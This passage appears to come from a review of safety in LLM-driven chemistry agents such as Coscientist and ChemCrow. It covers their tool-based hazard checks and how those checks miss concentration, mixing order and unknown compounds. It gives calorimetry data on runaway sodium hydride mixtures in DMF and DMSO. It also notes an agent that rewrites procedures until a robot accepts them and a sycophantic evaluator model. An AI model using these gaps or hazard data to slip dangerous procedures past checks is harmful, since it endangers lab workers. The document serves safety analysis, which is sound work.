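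The laboratory ran one of the resulting programs, an analysis of a caffeine sample by liquid chromatography. The Planner did not set most of the conditions; the company's software chose the separating column, the solvents and how their proportions changed during the run. The results showed that the instrument had injected an air bubble along with the sample, and Boiko and colleagues took this as a reason to develop automatic quality control.

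Any limit on a mixture assumes that the instruments dispense what the program specified. Here they did not quite do so, although a bubble in a caffeine sample is harmless. Ben Kline of Emerald Cloud Lab, who co-wrote the Coscientist paper, later worked on this problem with Gusev and colleagues in *Machine Learning anomaly detection of automated HPLC experiments in the Cloud Laboratory* (2025).

In a separate test, the team gave the documentation search a catalogue of 1,110 samples from the laboratory's shelves. A search for "acetonitrile" returned all the relevant entries. The agent only searched for samples and did not run reactions with them. But the test shows how quickly the eleven-substance plate could be replaced by a much larger set. The 1,110 samples make 615,495 pairs, too many for a chemist to look up before a campaign.

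The agent was also less reliable when it chose from a long list. In a computer-only test, the team asked it to propose reactions of five common types using compounds from a large database. The number of valid reactions it proposed varied by reaction type and from run to run.

### The optimization game

The team compared the model with an optimizer in a game based on two published datasets, in which chemists had measured the yield of every combination of conditions. One dataset covered a Suzuki reaction with different ligands (molecules that attach to the palladium and adjust its reactivity), bases and solvents. The other covered a Buchwald–Hartwig reaction, which forms carbon–nitrogen bonds, with different ligands, bases and additives. On each turn, the model chose a combination and gave a chemical reason for it, the software looked up the yield, and the model used the result to make its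 next choice.

A game lasted at most 20 turns, enough to try 5.2% of the roughly 385 combinations in the first set and 6.9% of the roughly 290 in the second. The only hard rule was that the model had to write its choice in JSON, a standard data format. The software notified the model if it could not read the answer.

Boiko and colleagues scored each turn by

normalized advantage = (yield − average yield) ÷ (best yield − average yield)

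where the average and the best are taken over the whole set. If the average yield is 40% and the best is 90%, a choice that gives 65% scores 0.5 and one that gives 15% scores −0.5. Picking at random scores 0 on average. A second measure, the normalized maximum advantage, records the best score so far, so it can only rise or stay level.

On the Suzuki data, GPT-4's scores rose over the game, which suggests it used earlier results. Its first guesses were better when the prompt also included ten yields from random combinations, but it reached the same best score without them. GPT-3.5, an older model, often failed to write valid JSON, which left few results to analyse. GPT-4 beat Bayesian optimization on both measures, with or without the ten yields.

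Bayesian optimization's score per turn stayed near zero throughout. The team says this may reflect a different balance between trying new conditions and repeating good ones, so the best score so far is the fairer measure. They also could not tell whether GPT-4's training text contained the datasets, but they argue that its first guesses would have been better if it had. This makes it less likely that the model had memorized the yields, but it could still have read general advice drawn from the same experiments. Later comparisons have not settled how good these models are at the task. The Carnegie Mellon group's *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers* (2025) favours the models, while Yeow, Xiao and colleagues are more sceptical in *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*.

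The result hardly matters for safety, because the worst outcome in the game was a wasted turn. Neither dataset varied temperature or concentration, the two variables in the hazard bound T + 83c ≤ 82, and every Suzuki reaction ran at 100 °C for one minute. The JSON rule would not have blocked dangerous requests, since a request for 400 °C can be valid JSON.

### What limited the chemistry

Several things kept Coscientist's experiments mild. Most came with the equipment, and none was a hazard limit that a chemist had written down for that purpose.

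| Limit | Where it came from | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven substances on the plate | The people who filled it | Proportions and order of mixing |
| Volumes of a few hundred microlitres | The robot's pipettes and the wells | Concentration |
| Highest temperature of the heater-shaker | The device | Any lower temperature, for any length of time |
| Table of measured yields (game only) | The chemists who measured them | Nothing physical, as no reaction ran |

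The small volume did the most to prevent a thermal accident. The invented reaction gives off 150 kJ per mole, so a well holding 200 microlitres at 0.5 M contains 0.1 millimoles and can release 15 joules, which would warm a teaspoon of water by less than 1 °C. A litre of the same mixture would release 75 kilojoules, 5,000 times as much. But this limit on volume comes from the robot, and the EXPERIMENT command can also print a procedure for a person to carry out. A chemist who followed the same plan in a one-litre flask would lose the protection.

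In the cross-coupling test, no ingredient could become more concentrated than the stock solution people had prepared, because mixing stocks only dilutes them. The software did not enforce this limit, and Coscientist would have accepted stronger stocks. Mixing equal volumes of two 2 M solutions gives 1.0 M of each reactant, and at that concentration the invented reaction, run at 60 °C, could reach about 143 °C in the worst case. No part of the system calculates this temperature. In a laboratory where the agent can order solids and dissolve them itself, the stock solutions no longer limit the concentration.

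The Planner also chose the order of addition. Chemists often add one reactant slowly so that each portion reacts before the next arrives. Adding all of a reactant at once at 0.5 M can make the invented mixture heat itself by 42 °C. If the reactant is added in ten equal portions, and each is used up before the next, the unreacted material can heat the mixture by only about 4 °C at any moment, and stopping the pump stops the reaction. The two procedures have the same ingredients, temperature and final concentration, so even the function T + 83c ≤ 82 would not distinguish between them. A chemist who relies on slow addition has to write it down as a separate limit.

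Finally, when the team asked for a synthesis without supplying a plate, the agent found the reagents on the web. Asked to make ibuprofen, it found a route whose first step uses aluminium chloride, a solid that reacts violently with water and gives off hydrogen chloride, a corrosive gas. The log that Boiko and colleagues published in the preprint contains the weights of two starting materials for a 100-milligram batch, but no amount for the aluminium chloride, no solvent, no temperature and no order of addition. The search model's answer includes a suggestion to add more catalyst to improve the yield. The log ends with a request for the cloud laboratory's procedure, so it records only a plan.

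Web search made the plans more accurate. The team compared models on seven compounds and graded each plan from 1 to 5 for chemical correctness and detail. GPT-4 with search earned top marks in every trial for four of the compounds, and every model without search got ibuprofen wrong. The scale did not cover hazards, so a plan could score 5 without any warnings. The agent's sources may also have made warnings less likely. About half the pages it retrieved in the cross-coupling test were from Wikipedia, and the version of the agent described in the preprint skipped PDF files, the format suppliers usually use for safety data sheets.

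### What the group said about safety

The safety discussion in the article's supplement is a short study of deliberate misuse, with less attention to accidents. The team examined whether the agent would help make illicit drugs or chemical weapons. They made none of these substances and withheld the full code and prompts.

The preprint by Boiko and colleagues recommends that a person review and approve potentially sensitive experiments, especially those with harmful substances or methods, and that specialists oversee the agent's physical actions. It also recommends keeping the information sources accurate and controlling access to the system. Of these measures, only the human review could have caught an overheating mixture, but it was advice to future users, and the software has no step that waits for approval. The preprint adds that closely monitored cloud laboratories are safer than machines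 that are simply connected to the internet, because the large companies that run them screen and monitor customers' requests. That argument is about misuse, but a company that checks every order might also notice an accidental hazard.

When the article appeared, Gomes said that researchers had a responsibility to acknowledge what could go wrong and to provide "solutions and fail-safes" (Duffy, 2023, *CMU-Designed Artificially Intelligent Coscientist Automates Scientific Discovery*). His later statements are mostly about how far to trust a model's answers. In June 2025 he objected to the idea that using a language model in research is like consulting an oracle (Smith, 2025, *Team Provides a Roadmap for Large Language Models in Chemical Research*). He has also co-founded a consultancy that evaluates such models on scientific work, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Gabe Gomes*.

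In an interview published by Scientific American in March 2026, Gomes said that the group had used the system to build one of the largest experimental datasets on reaction rates, which chemists rarely collect because the work is laborious. He also warned that training models to be helpful can make them sycophantic, a problem for users who are unaware of the gaps in their knowledge. A model that tends to agree with its user can't be relied on to object when the user unknowingly asks for something dangerous. Gomes's rule is "Trust but verify", meaning that he checks an answer before accepting it as true. A chemist can check a result after the reaction, but somebody has to check a concentration or an order of addition before the robot starts.

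## ChemCrow: safety checks as tools the model may call

Unlike Coscientist, ChemCrow can look up whether a substance is dangerous before a robot makes it. Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023), of the Swiss university EPFL, the University of Rochester and IBM Research, described the agent in the preprint *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, which appeared in the same month as Coscientist's. Nature Machine Intelligence published the final version under the same title in May 2024 (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024). Three of ChemCrow's tools deal with safety, and none takes a concentration or a temperature as input.

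### Eighteen tools in a loop

ChemCrow consists of GPT-4, a prompt that describes each available tool, and software that runs the tools. It uses the ReAct loop, in which GPT-4 alternates between written reasoning and tool calls until it gives a final answer. The team set GPT-4's temperature to 0.1, so it rarely chooses unlikely words.

The article counts 18 tools, although its methods section describes 19:

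- Four general tools search the web, search the literature, run Python code and put questions to the user.
- Eight molecule tools do jobs such as converting a name into a structure, finding a price, measuring how alike two molecules are, and listing a molecule's functional groups (the groups of atoms that largely determine how it reacts).
- Three safety tools check for controlled chemicals, check for explosives and summarize hazards.
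- Four reaction tools classify a reaction, predict its product, plan a synthesis and run it on a robot.

In Coscientist, GPT-4 itself worked out the volumes and chose the temperatures. ChemCrow gets its first draft of a procedure from ReactionPlanner, which sends the target molecule to specialized IBM models. These models work backwards to simpler starting materials, then predict the steps, solvents and conditions. A model trained for this job is probably less likely than GPT-4 to suggest something unreasonable, but no stated safety limit applies to its predictions.

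### Four syntheses on a remote robot

ChemCrow ran its physical experiments on RoboRXN, an IBM robotic laboratory that users control over the internet. When asked to plan and carry out the synthesis of an insect repellent, it chose the common repellent DEET and made it. It also made three known thiourea organocatalysts (metal-free catalysts), named after the chemists Schreiner, Ricci and Takemoto. One task was to find a catalyst of this type for a particular reaction and then make it, so ChemCrow had to choose the molecule as well as the route.

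All four syntheses gave the expected compound. Bran and colleagues add that a person with the same tools could have used them one by one, "with likely the same result".

According to the supplement to *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, each reaction ran in a 100-millilitre steel vessel under nitrogen, in 15 to 19 millilitres of liquid, at 25 or 60 °C. The listed volumes imply concentrations between 0.02 and 0.17 M, although for two of the catalysts, the listed millimole amounts are ten times what those volumes would contain. Even if the DEET synthesis, the most concentrated, released as much heat as the invented reaction, its mixture could heat itself by only about 14 °C. The reactions were mild, so their success gives little information about how well ChemCrow's checks handle dangerous ones.

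### How chemists and a language model graded the answers

Bran and colleagues compared ChemCrow with GPT-4 alone, which had no tools and was prompted to act as an expert chemist. The 14 tasks included planning a synthesis of aspirin, proposing new catalysts and explaining reaction mechanisms. Four expert chemists graded the answers for correct chemistry, quality of reasoning and completeness. To hide which system wrote each answer, the team shuffled the order and added a step that rewrote ChemCrow's answers in the style of an ordinary assistant.

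*A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* (Ramos, Collison and White, 2024) reports that the chemists' scores averaged 9.24 out of 10 for ChemCrow and 4.79 for GPT-4. White is also one of ChemCrow's developers. ChemCrow's lead came from correctness and completeness. The two systems reasoned about equally well, as expected, since GPT-4 does the reasoning in both. GPT-4 alone did better on a few easy targets, such as DEET and paracetamol, where it could answer from memory.

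The team also had a separate GPT-4, called EvaluatorGPT, grade the answers, and it gave higher grades to GPT-4 alone than to ChemCrow. The answers on Takemoto's catalyst show why the team stopped trusting it. GPT-4's six-step route used thiophosgene, which is highly toxic, and carbon disulfide, which is highly flammable, and it would not have produced the catalyst. ChemCrow proposed a single step at 25 °C. EvaluatorGPT gave GPT-4 the higher grade and praised its "deep understanding of organic synthesis". EvaluatorGPT was a 2023 model, but the result suggests caution about using a second language model to review plans for hazards.

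None of the chemists' three scales covered hazards, so the 9.24 is a score for chemistry.

Bran and colleagues ran one task five times, asking what a reaction would produce with each of two catalysts. The tools returned the right products every time, but in two runs GPT-4 misread the structure of the second product and explained the wrong chemistry. This matters for the safety tools because, except for hits that stop the agent outright, hazard warnings also reach the model as text it has to interpret.

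### What each safety tool looks up

| Tool | Input | Source | When it runs | On a hit | With no record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlledChemicalCheck | Registry number or structure | International lists of chemical weapons and their precursors | Automatically, on a request to plan or run a synthesis | The agent stops | Compares the structure with those on the lists and warns if one is similar |
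| ExplosiveCheck | Name or registry number | PubChem, a public database of chemicals | Automatically, on a request for a synthesis | Warning or error | The article does not say |
| SafetySummary | A molecule | PubChem | When the model calls it | Summary of hazards and precautions | GPT-4 fills the gap and must say so |

ControlledChemicalCheck is mainly a safeguard against misuse. In the June 2023 preprint, Bran and colleagues called it ChemicalWeaponCheck and said it was meant to reduce the risk of misuse, while in the journal version they said it was meant to reduce "unintended risks". It would do little to prevent accidents beyond stopping a chemist who unknowingly asked for one of the listed substances. The tool warns when its similarity score is above 0.35. This score is the number of structural features two molecules share, divided by the number found in at least one of them.

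ExplosiveCheck is more relevant to accidents. It checks whether a molecule is rated "Explosive" under the Globally Harmonized System, the international scheme behind the hazard symbols on chemical bottles. In one of the 14 tasks, ChemCrow found that a molecule similar to nitroglycerin was explosive and stopped before planning a synthesis.

SafetySummary uses GPT-4 to condense a substance's PubChem entry into four topics: risks to the operator, general hazard ratings, environmental risks, and whether the substance is controlled. Where PubChem has no data, GPT-4 fills the gaps, which Bran and colleagues write "ensures complete, accessible information". This makes the summary look complete, but the hazard may never have been measured, and text from GPT-4 can't replace that measurement, even when it is labelled.

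According to the supplement, ChemCrow follows its safety workflow every time it receives a prompt. It is less clear how firmly the software enforces each step. In the October 2023 preprint, Bran and colleagues described the guidelines as hard-coded, meaning that ordinary program code runs them. The journal version describes "a combination of hard-coded and prompted guidelines". A prompted guideline is a written instruction to GPT-4, such as to check safety information before going further. GPT-4 will usually follow it, but no program code ensures that it does.

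The team offers a few examples as evidence that the checks work. ChemCrow stopped at a controlled chemical and at the nitroglycerin relative, but went ahead with paracetamol, adding general safety advice. The article gives no figures for how many dangerous requests the checks miss or how many harmless ones they block. Other groups would struggle to measure this, because the first public release left out synthesis planning and execution. The ChemCrow page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, still warns that the package lacks some of the tools and will not reproduce the paper's results.

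### The invented reaction passes every check

Suppose ChemCrow's procedure for the invented reaction calls for 60 °C and a concentration of 1.0 M, at which the reaction could reach about 143 °C in the worst case. The product is not on any list of controlled chemicals, and PubChem does not rate it as explosive. SafetySummary, if GPT-4 calls it, might recommend gloves and good ventilation. None of these results would lead anyone to lower the concentration.

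The tools would have returned the same answers for 0.1 M at 20 °C, which is harmless. An identity check receives only the name or structure of a substance, so it gives the same answer whatever the reaction conditions. Of the 120 experiments in the enlarged search space, 18 break the limit T + 83c ≤ 82. An identity check on the product would either pass all 120 or stop all 120.

The safety check also can't detect mixing order, because the substances are the same whether the robot adds a reactant slowly or all at once. Looking up substances one at a time also misses incompatible pairs. For example, DMSO, which chemists removed from OpenAI's plates, is a common laboratory solvent and not a classified explosive.

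As the article describes them, the automatic checks also look at the molecule the user wants to make, not its ingredients. DEET is safe enough to sell as a skin lotion, but ChemCrow made it from 3-methylbenzoyl chloride, a corrosive liquid that reacts with water and releases hydrogen chloride.

A laboratory needs identity checks as well as limits on reaction conditions. A cool, dilute reaction could satisfy T + 83c ≤ 82 and still make an explosive product, which ExplosiveCheck might catch.

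A new compound is harder to check, because there may be nothing to look up. In one demonstration, the team asked ChemCrow to help find a new chromophore, a molecule that absorbs light of a particular colour. ChemCrow trained a statistical model on existing measurements and used it to pick a candidate from a pool of 35 molecules, and human chemists then made it. According to the supplement, the team had kept only molecules that did not appear in patents or in PubChem. That left PubChem, the database behind ExplosiveCheck and SafetySummary, with no entry for any candidate in the pool.

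That chromophore was presumably harmless, and trained people made it in small amounts. But the goal is often a new molecule, and the similarity comparison in ControlledChemicalCheck covers only the listed weapons and precursors, not explosives. Another ChemCrow tool, FuncGroups, could have helped. It identifies functional groups from a molecule's structure, so it needs no database record, and chemists know several groups that tend to make molecules unstable. The article presents FuncGroups as an aid to understanding reactivity and does not include it in the safety checks.

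### A procedure that can run

RoboRXN runs its own check on each procedure before the robot carries it out. Typical errors are "not enough solvent" and "invalid purify action". A person usually has to fix these, but in ChemCrow a language model reads the errors, edits the procedure and resubmits it until the platform accepts it. The agent then asks the user for permission to start.

Bran and colleagues say this ability to adapt procedures helps with "alleviating lab safety concerns", but both of their examples are about whether the robot can carry out the steps. The article mentions no test of heat, pressure or compatibility.

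A change that lets a procedure run can also make it safer. ChemCrow's plan for Takemoto's catalyst called for 0.2 millilitres of solvent, and the robot used 14.7. The supplement doesn't explain the change, but "not enough solvent" is a likely reason, since a millilitre of liquid is very little in a 100-millilitre reactor. If both reactants came as 1 M solutions, as they did in the actual run, the change diluted the mixture from 0.3 M to about 0.02 M. Assuming the same heat of reaction as in the invented example, the possible temperature rise would fall from 25 °C to under 2 °C.

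This protection was a side effect of the vessel's size. Fifteen millilitres of the invented mixture at 1.0 M would pass a minimum-volume rule.

Repairing a procedure until it passes could also make it more dangerous. Suppose a procedure adds a reactant in ten portions and the platform rejects the wording of that step. Replacing it with a single addition would clear the error but raise the possible self-heating at 0.5 M from 4 °C to 42 °C. Nothing in the article suggests that this happened, but the loop does not check for it, because its only feedback is whether the platform accepts the procedure.

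Someone could notice a bad concentration only when the user is asked for permission. Whether the user would notice depends on what they see and understand, and the article describes neither. It does say that ChemCrow lowers the entry barrier for non-experts, who are least likely to spot the problem.

### The case against more safeguards

The developers write in the supplement that GPT-4 still makes errors of logic, which "external tools cannot fully rectify", and that ChemCrow can't be expected to outperform the planning software it relies on. They also warn that people may have accidents if they act on its recommendations, and they encourage users to check its answers against the literature and expert opinion.

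The October 2023 preprint of ChemCrow suggests adding further safety checks and expert review. The journal version drops this suggestion and argues that extensive safeguards "are not currently essential" because ChemCrow's risks resemble those of using the individual tools, though new tools might change that.

The argument is reasonable for the tools that only return information, but weaker for ReactionExecute. A chemist who uses the planning software by hand has to read the procedure to fix the solvent volume, and may notice an alarming temperature while doing so. ChemCrow makes the fix itself, so the chemist no longer has to read the procedure. According to the article, human operators and expert chemists also review any automated platform heavily, which is probably true of IBM's. If so, the four syntheses were safe partly because of those people, and a laboratory that copied only the software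 would not get the same protection.

### Do tools make the answers better?

ChemCrow's developers tested it on 14 tasks, too few to show where tools help. Yu, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Tooling or Not Tooling?*, ran a much larger comparison. They built an improved agent, ChemAgent, with 29 tools, 16 of them new, and tested it against ChemCrow and against the underlying models without tools. The questions came from a set of 14 specialized tasks, with 50 examples of each, and from two sets of exam questions. These are some of the scores, in per cent, when all three systems used the model GPT-4o:

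| Task | GPT-4o alone | ChemCrow | ChemAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a reaction's product | 12 | 72 | 78 |
| Suggest starting materials | 0 | 8 | 42 |
| Turn a systematic name into a structure | 0 | 10 | 64 |
| Judge whether a molecule is toxic | 36 | 62 | 82 |
| School and college exam questions | 80.5 | 43.3 | 71.0 |
| Graduate-level questions | 40.5 | 27.5 | 33.8 |

Tools helped a great deal when they could produce the answer more or less directly. On exam questions, which need knowledge and several steps of reasoning, both agents did worse than the same model without tools. A chemist who reviewed ChemAgent's mistakes with the team attributed 99% of those on the specialized tasks to the tools and 92% of those on the college-level questions to reasoning. Yu and colleagues suspect that choosing tools and interpreting their output distracts the model from the problem, but they did not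 test this.

The toxicity scores look encouraging for safety tools, but they depended on which model ChemCrow used. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of GPT-4o, ChemCrow scored 34%, while Claude alone scored 50%. The low score for names also matters, because an identity check is useless if the agent looks up the wrong molecule. Both models are well behind today's, and newer ones may use tools better.

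Assessing a mixture for hazards probably needs both skills. Looking up a heat of reaction suits a tool. Working out that this reaction needs the calculation, and that 83 degrees per mole per litre no longer applies in a different solvent, is closer to what the exam questions test. GPT-4 could have computed T + 83c in ChemCrow's Python tool, but only if its reasoning first led it to that calculation. If a chemist puts the same sum in an optimizer's constraint function, the program evaluates it for every proposal.

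Yu and colleagues found that several of ChemCrow's tools no longer worked, including the one that predicts reaction products, and *Accelerating Catalyst Materials Discovery With Large Artificial Intelligence Models* (2026) still lists fragile dependencies and unreliable tool calls among practical problems. A failed product prediction is a nuisance, but if a hazard lookup fails, the agent needs a rule that tells it to stop, because it could otherwise mistake the error message for a search that found no hazards.

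ChemAgent's 29 tools include a toxicity predictor but none of ChemCrow's three safety tools, so the comparison did not test those three. The same research group later published a hazard lookup, ChemMCP's *SafetyCheck*, in a version dated June 2025. Given the structure of ethanol, it returns a warning that the liquid is highly flammable and advice to ensure good ventilation. It does not accept an amount or a temperature as input.

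## Free choice of reagents and reaction types as a source of hazard

Suppose a chemist tries to make ChemCrow safe by adding the rule T + 83c ≤ 82 to its software, so that the robot receives only procedures that satisfy it. The rule is correct for one reaction in one solvent. An agent with free choice can change the solvent, the reagents or the type of reaction between runs, and each change requires a different rule.

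### A limit that moves with every choice

Take the same reaction in a solvent that boils at 66 °C, as tetrahydrofuran does, and assume that a litre of it absorbs about as much heat as before. The limit becomes T + 83c ≤ 66, and the highest concentration it allows at 40 °C falls from 0.50 to about 0.31 M. A vial at 0.50 M and 40 °C, which only just passed in the old solvent, could now reach 82 °C, 16 degrees above the boiling point. Different reagents change the 83 as well:

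| What the agent changes | Limit | Highest concentration at 40 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | T + 83c ≤ 82 | 0.50 M |
| Solvent, to one boiling at 66 °C | T + 83c ≤ 66 | 0.31 M |
| Reagent, to one releasing 300 kJ per mole | T + 167c ≤ 82 | 0.25 M |
| Both | T + 167c ≤ 66 | 0.16 M |
| Reagent, to one with no heat data | T + ?c ≤ 82 | Impossible to calculate |

An optimizer can handle such changes if the chemist lists the options beforehand. For six solvents and four reagents, the chemist finds the boiling points, heat capacities and heats of reaction once, and the constraint function uses the relevant values for each proposal. An agent with free choice needs these values for anything it might propose.

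The limit's effect then depends on how the software handles missing numbers. If it refuses the run, the agent loses much of its freedom, because data are scarcest for new chemistry. If it allows the run, the limit protects people only from familiar reactions. If a programmer carelessly stored an unknown heat of reaction as zero, the formula would predict no temperature rise and allow any concentration.

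The agent could try to calculate the missing heat. In the Crucible benchmark, Liu and colleagues gave agents quantum-chemistry software and asked for the energies of 70 reactions and molecular shapes. The best model came within 1 kilocalorie per mole (about 4 kJ) on 81% of them. An error of that size would change the 83 by only about 2, so calculation could fill many of the gaps. But the agent calculates only the reaction it intends, so it would miss the heat released if the solvent broke down or two reagents reacted in an unintended way.

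A new type of reaction can also need a new kind of limit, such as one on pressure or rate of addition, and T + 83c includes neither variable. A chemist working with one fixed reaction decides once which variables matter, but when the choice of reaction is open, someone has to decide again for every proposal. The software reports no error if everyone forgets a variable.

### Counting the combinations

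The 1,110 samples in the catalogue that Coscientist searched can be combined into 615,495 pairs or about 227 million triples. At one minute per pair, a chemist would need about 10,000 hours, or five working years, to look up the pairs alone. A typical cross-coupling uses five substances (two reactants, a catalyst, a base and a solvent), and there are about 14 trillion ways to pick five samples from the catalogue.

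Nobody has to check all of these. A mixture of five substances contains only ten pairs, which a program can look up in a moment, so free choice is much less alarming than it looks from the figure of 227 million. But this means trusting the lookup table completely, since no chemist has read through the list of possible pairs. The table also doesn't cover the ten triples, five groups of four and full mixture that the same substances form.

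A reaction can also produce substances that were not among its ingredients. In the talk *Potential Explosion Hazards with Using DMSO and DMF in Chemical Reactions*, Yang (2020), a process chemist at the agricultural company Corteva, explains that certain reactive chlorides attack DMSO. The by-products include acids, which can make the remaining DMSO decompose at a lower temperature and more violently. A program that looks up only the ingredients would miss these acids.

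*Chemical Reactivity Hazards*, from the American workplace safety regulator OSHA, advises finding out which chemicals are in the workplace and then which of them react with each other. A laboratory whose agent can order new reagents can't finish the first step, because the agent can keep adding chemicals to the list.

### Tables, handbooks and calorimeters

Chemists often first consult the Chemical Reactivity Worksheet, a free program that the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and the Environmental Protection Agency developed for storage and spills. NOAA's *New tool predicts how 5,200 chemicals could interact* describes a version made with the chemical company Dow. The program assigns each substance to one or more reactive groups, such as ethers or strong bases, and looks up each pair of groups in a table. *Using the Chemical Reactivity Worksheet*, from the American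 Institute of Chemical Engineers, gives the number of groups as 68, so the table needs only 2,278 entries for pairs of different groups.

In *CRW 2.0*, Johnson and Farr describe how they rebuilt the table for an earlier version with 43 groups. Covering every pair of its roughly 6,000 chemicals would have taken up to 18 million entries, so they picked four to ten typical compounds for each group and searched the literature for dangerous reactions between those compounds and any one other substance. Two such reactions were usually enough for them to flag the whole pair of groups.

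This makes the table cautious, and Johnson and Farr concede that it gives many false alarms. A false alarm in a storeroom wastes some shelf space, but it is a bigger nuisance in synthesis, where chemists mix substances to make them react. Blocking every flagged pair would prevent much useful chemistry, while letting the agent justify exceptions would make the filter depend on the agent's judgement again.

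The table also misses real hazards. Johnson and Farr left out reactions above about 100 °C or 3 atmospheres and reactions that need a catalyst. Those exclusions are reasonable for a spill, but the cross-couplings that agents often run use palladium catalysts, and every Suzuki reaction in Coscientist's optimization game ran at 100 °C. AIChE warns on its page that three or more substances may react in ways that the pairwise results do not predict, and that a catalyst can make a hazard greater than the program indicates.

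Errors in the table can go unnoticed too. AIChE's *CRW v 4.0.2*, a notice about a later update, lists 17 strong reducing agents that the program had classed as mild. Until the correction, the program failed to predict some known hazards. Johnson and Farr say that nobody should rely on it alone for process safety.

*Bretherick's Handbook of Reactive Chemical Hazards*, the main source for the rebuilt table, collects reports of accidents and violent reactions. *Evaluate reactivity with limited resources*, an article in the trade magazine *Chemical Processing*, recommends the handbook because suppliers' safety data sheets are often incomplete. A pair with no entry in the handbook may be harmless, or nobody may have published an accident involving it. Johnson and Farr could link only 297 of their 540 flagged pairs of groups to a published source. Isocyanates, the family that includes the gas released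 at Bhopal, were among the groups with the least documentation.

A calorimeter measures the mixture itself, so it can reveal a hazard that nobody has documented. One type needs only a few milligrams. Another, the accelerating rate calorimeter, seals a few grams in a strong metal cell and tracks the temperature as the sample heats itself. A test takes hours and covers one composition, so nobody can test 14 trillion mixtures. A safe result at one concentration may also lead chemists to assume wrongly that another is safe, as happened with one of the most popular reagents in organic chemistry.

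### A common recipe that can explode

Sodium hydride is a strong base that chemists use to remove a hydrogen ion from a molecule so that the molecule will react. They commonly use it in the solvents DMF, DMSO and dimethylacetamide. *C&EN article* (Stuart, 2019), a mailing-list post relaying a report from the magazine Chemical & Engineering News, gives Yang's team's counts of papers describing these combinations from 2014 to 2018. Each year there were 38 to 62 in Organic Letters, 28 to 46 in the Journal of Organic Chemistry and 67 to 94 in the Journal of Medicinal Chemistry. That makes at least 665 papers in five years, in three respected journals.

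Reports of explosions from the same mixtures go back more than 50 years. The base attacks the solvent, which releases heat and gas, and both get worse as the mixture warms. Yang's team put sodium hydride and DMF in an accelerating rate calorimeter at two strengths:

| | About 10% sodium hydride by weight | About 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Self-heating begins | 76 °C | 40 °C |
| Fastest self-heating | 7 °C per minute | 635 °C per minute |
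| Heat released per gram | 528 J | More than 602 J |

The weaker mixture released 528 joules per gram and had a heat capacity of 2.01 joules per gram per degree, so it could heat itself by about 263 degrees if no heat escaped. In the test its temperature rose by only 125 degrees, from 76 to 201 °C, because more than half of the heat went into the metal cell. A large flask has less glass or metal to absorb heat relative to its contents.

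Sodium hydride was more hazardous in DMSO. A 4.5-gram sample containing about 10% sodium hydride began its main self-heating at 57 °C and burst a cell with an average bursting pressure of 14,500 pounds per square inch (about 1,000 atmospheres). The blast moved the instrument's housing. Sheng and Yang's *Explosion Hazards of Sodium Hydride with Polar Aprotic Solvents* puts the detonation at about 90 °C.

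Mixtures of DMSO with other bases start to decompose at much higher temperatures. Yang's slides give 235 °C for a sodium hydroxide solution and 257 °C for a carbonate. These figures come from a different calorimeter, which usually detects the start of decomposition at a higher temperature, but that would hardly account for a gap of nearly 180 degrees. The difference is lost when a chemist, a table or a language model groups all of these reagents simply as bases.

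Suppose the invented reaction needs sodium hydride, and the agent moves it into DMF, which boils at 153 °C. A program that updates only the boiling point would use the limit T + 83c ≤ 153. The proposal of 1.0 M at 60 °C, which failed the check in the original solvent, has a worst case of 143 °C and now passes. The higher-boiling solvent makes the check more permissive, even though the solvent itself has become the hazard. At 1.0 M the mixture would contain only 2 to 3% sodium hydride by weight, less than in either test, so it would probably start to decompose somewhat above 76 °C, though someone would have to measure the exact temperature.

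That dilution also helps explain why so many papers report no trouble. ACS GCI Pharmaceutical Roundtable's *Specific solvent issues with the SNAr reaction*, a guide for drug-industry chemists, says that many small experiments with sodium hydride in DMF pass without incident, but still advises against the combination because it can run away and explode. Success in a small, cool, dilute reaction is little evidence that a larger or warmer one is safe, and papers don't usually recommend procedures that led to explosions.

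Agents are likely to favor popular reagents and conditions. Coscientist searched the web for the conditions chemists normally use, and language models tend to write what appears most often in their training text. The training text of current models very likely includes the warnings about sodium hydride, and the models would probably repeat them if asked. However, an agent writing a procedure may not be prompted to mention them.

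### What papers leave out

Chemists themselves had plenty of opportunity to learn about the hazards of sodium hydride. The abstract of the team's 2019 paper, which Latimer (2019) sent to the same mailing list in *New Article*, calls them "underappreciated and undercommunicated" despite reports from the 1960s. A reply under the same heading announced that the Chemical Safety Library, a database of reactions that went wrong, had just added three entries from the paper. Four years later, the University of Iowa's *Safety Minute* (2023) was still bringing the same test results to chemists' attention.

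Ordinary papers are poor sources on hazards because they are written to report a product and how to make it. Stuart, the safety officer of an American college, writes in *Mining the Chemical Literature to Support Lab Risk Assessments* that laboratory risks are "poorly described" in the literature chemists use to plan their work. His example is a US patent for a reaction that uses sodium borohydride and gives off hydrogen. The powdered form dissolves quickly, and the reaction regularly catches fire when it is used. Pellets dissolve slowly enough to keep the hydrogen under control, but the patent does not mention them. The drug company BMS had two fires from this reaction in one year.

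An agent could copy every substance, amount and temperature from that patent correctly and still start a fire. Powder and pellets have the same name and structure, so an identity check would not help. Stuart says that information for recognizing a hazard is generally available, but information for assessing it in a particular procedure is scarce. The Chemical Safety Library collects such details but depends on volunteers.

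The records that chemists use to train and test models also contain simpler errors. Liu and colleagues drew some of their tasks from the Open Reaction Database, which includes entries that software extracted from patents. They found palladium, a metal catalyst, labelled as a solvent in thousands of reactions, and discarded 52,940 reactions because the reported conditions conflicted.

### How often agents choose badly

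Crucible provides the most direct recent figures on how well agents choose reactions and conditions. In 150 tasks, agents were given a reaction and had up to ten attempts to propose its reagents, solvents and temperature. They succeeded if any attempt matched the published set in every role, with the temperature within 10 °C. Success rates for the 14 models ranged from 25% to 45%. When agents planned whole routes, again with ten attempts, the best model matched the published route in 31% of tasks. Turning a written procedure into a structured protocol was easier, with all models scoring between 0.63 and 0.72 out of 1.

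These rates measure how often an agent's answer matches the published one, not how often it is unsafe. Several sets of conditions may work for the same reaction, so an answer that differs from the published one can still be good. An agent would also earn full marks for reproducing a dangerous published procedure, such as one that used sodium hydride in warm DMF.

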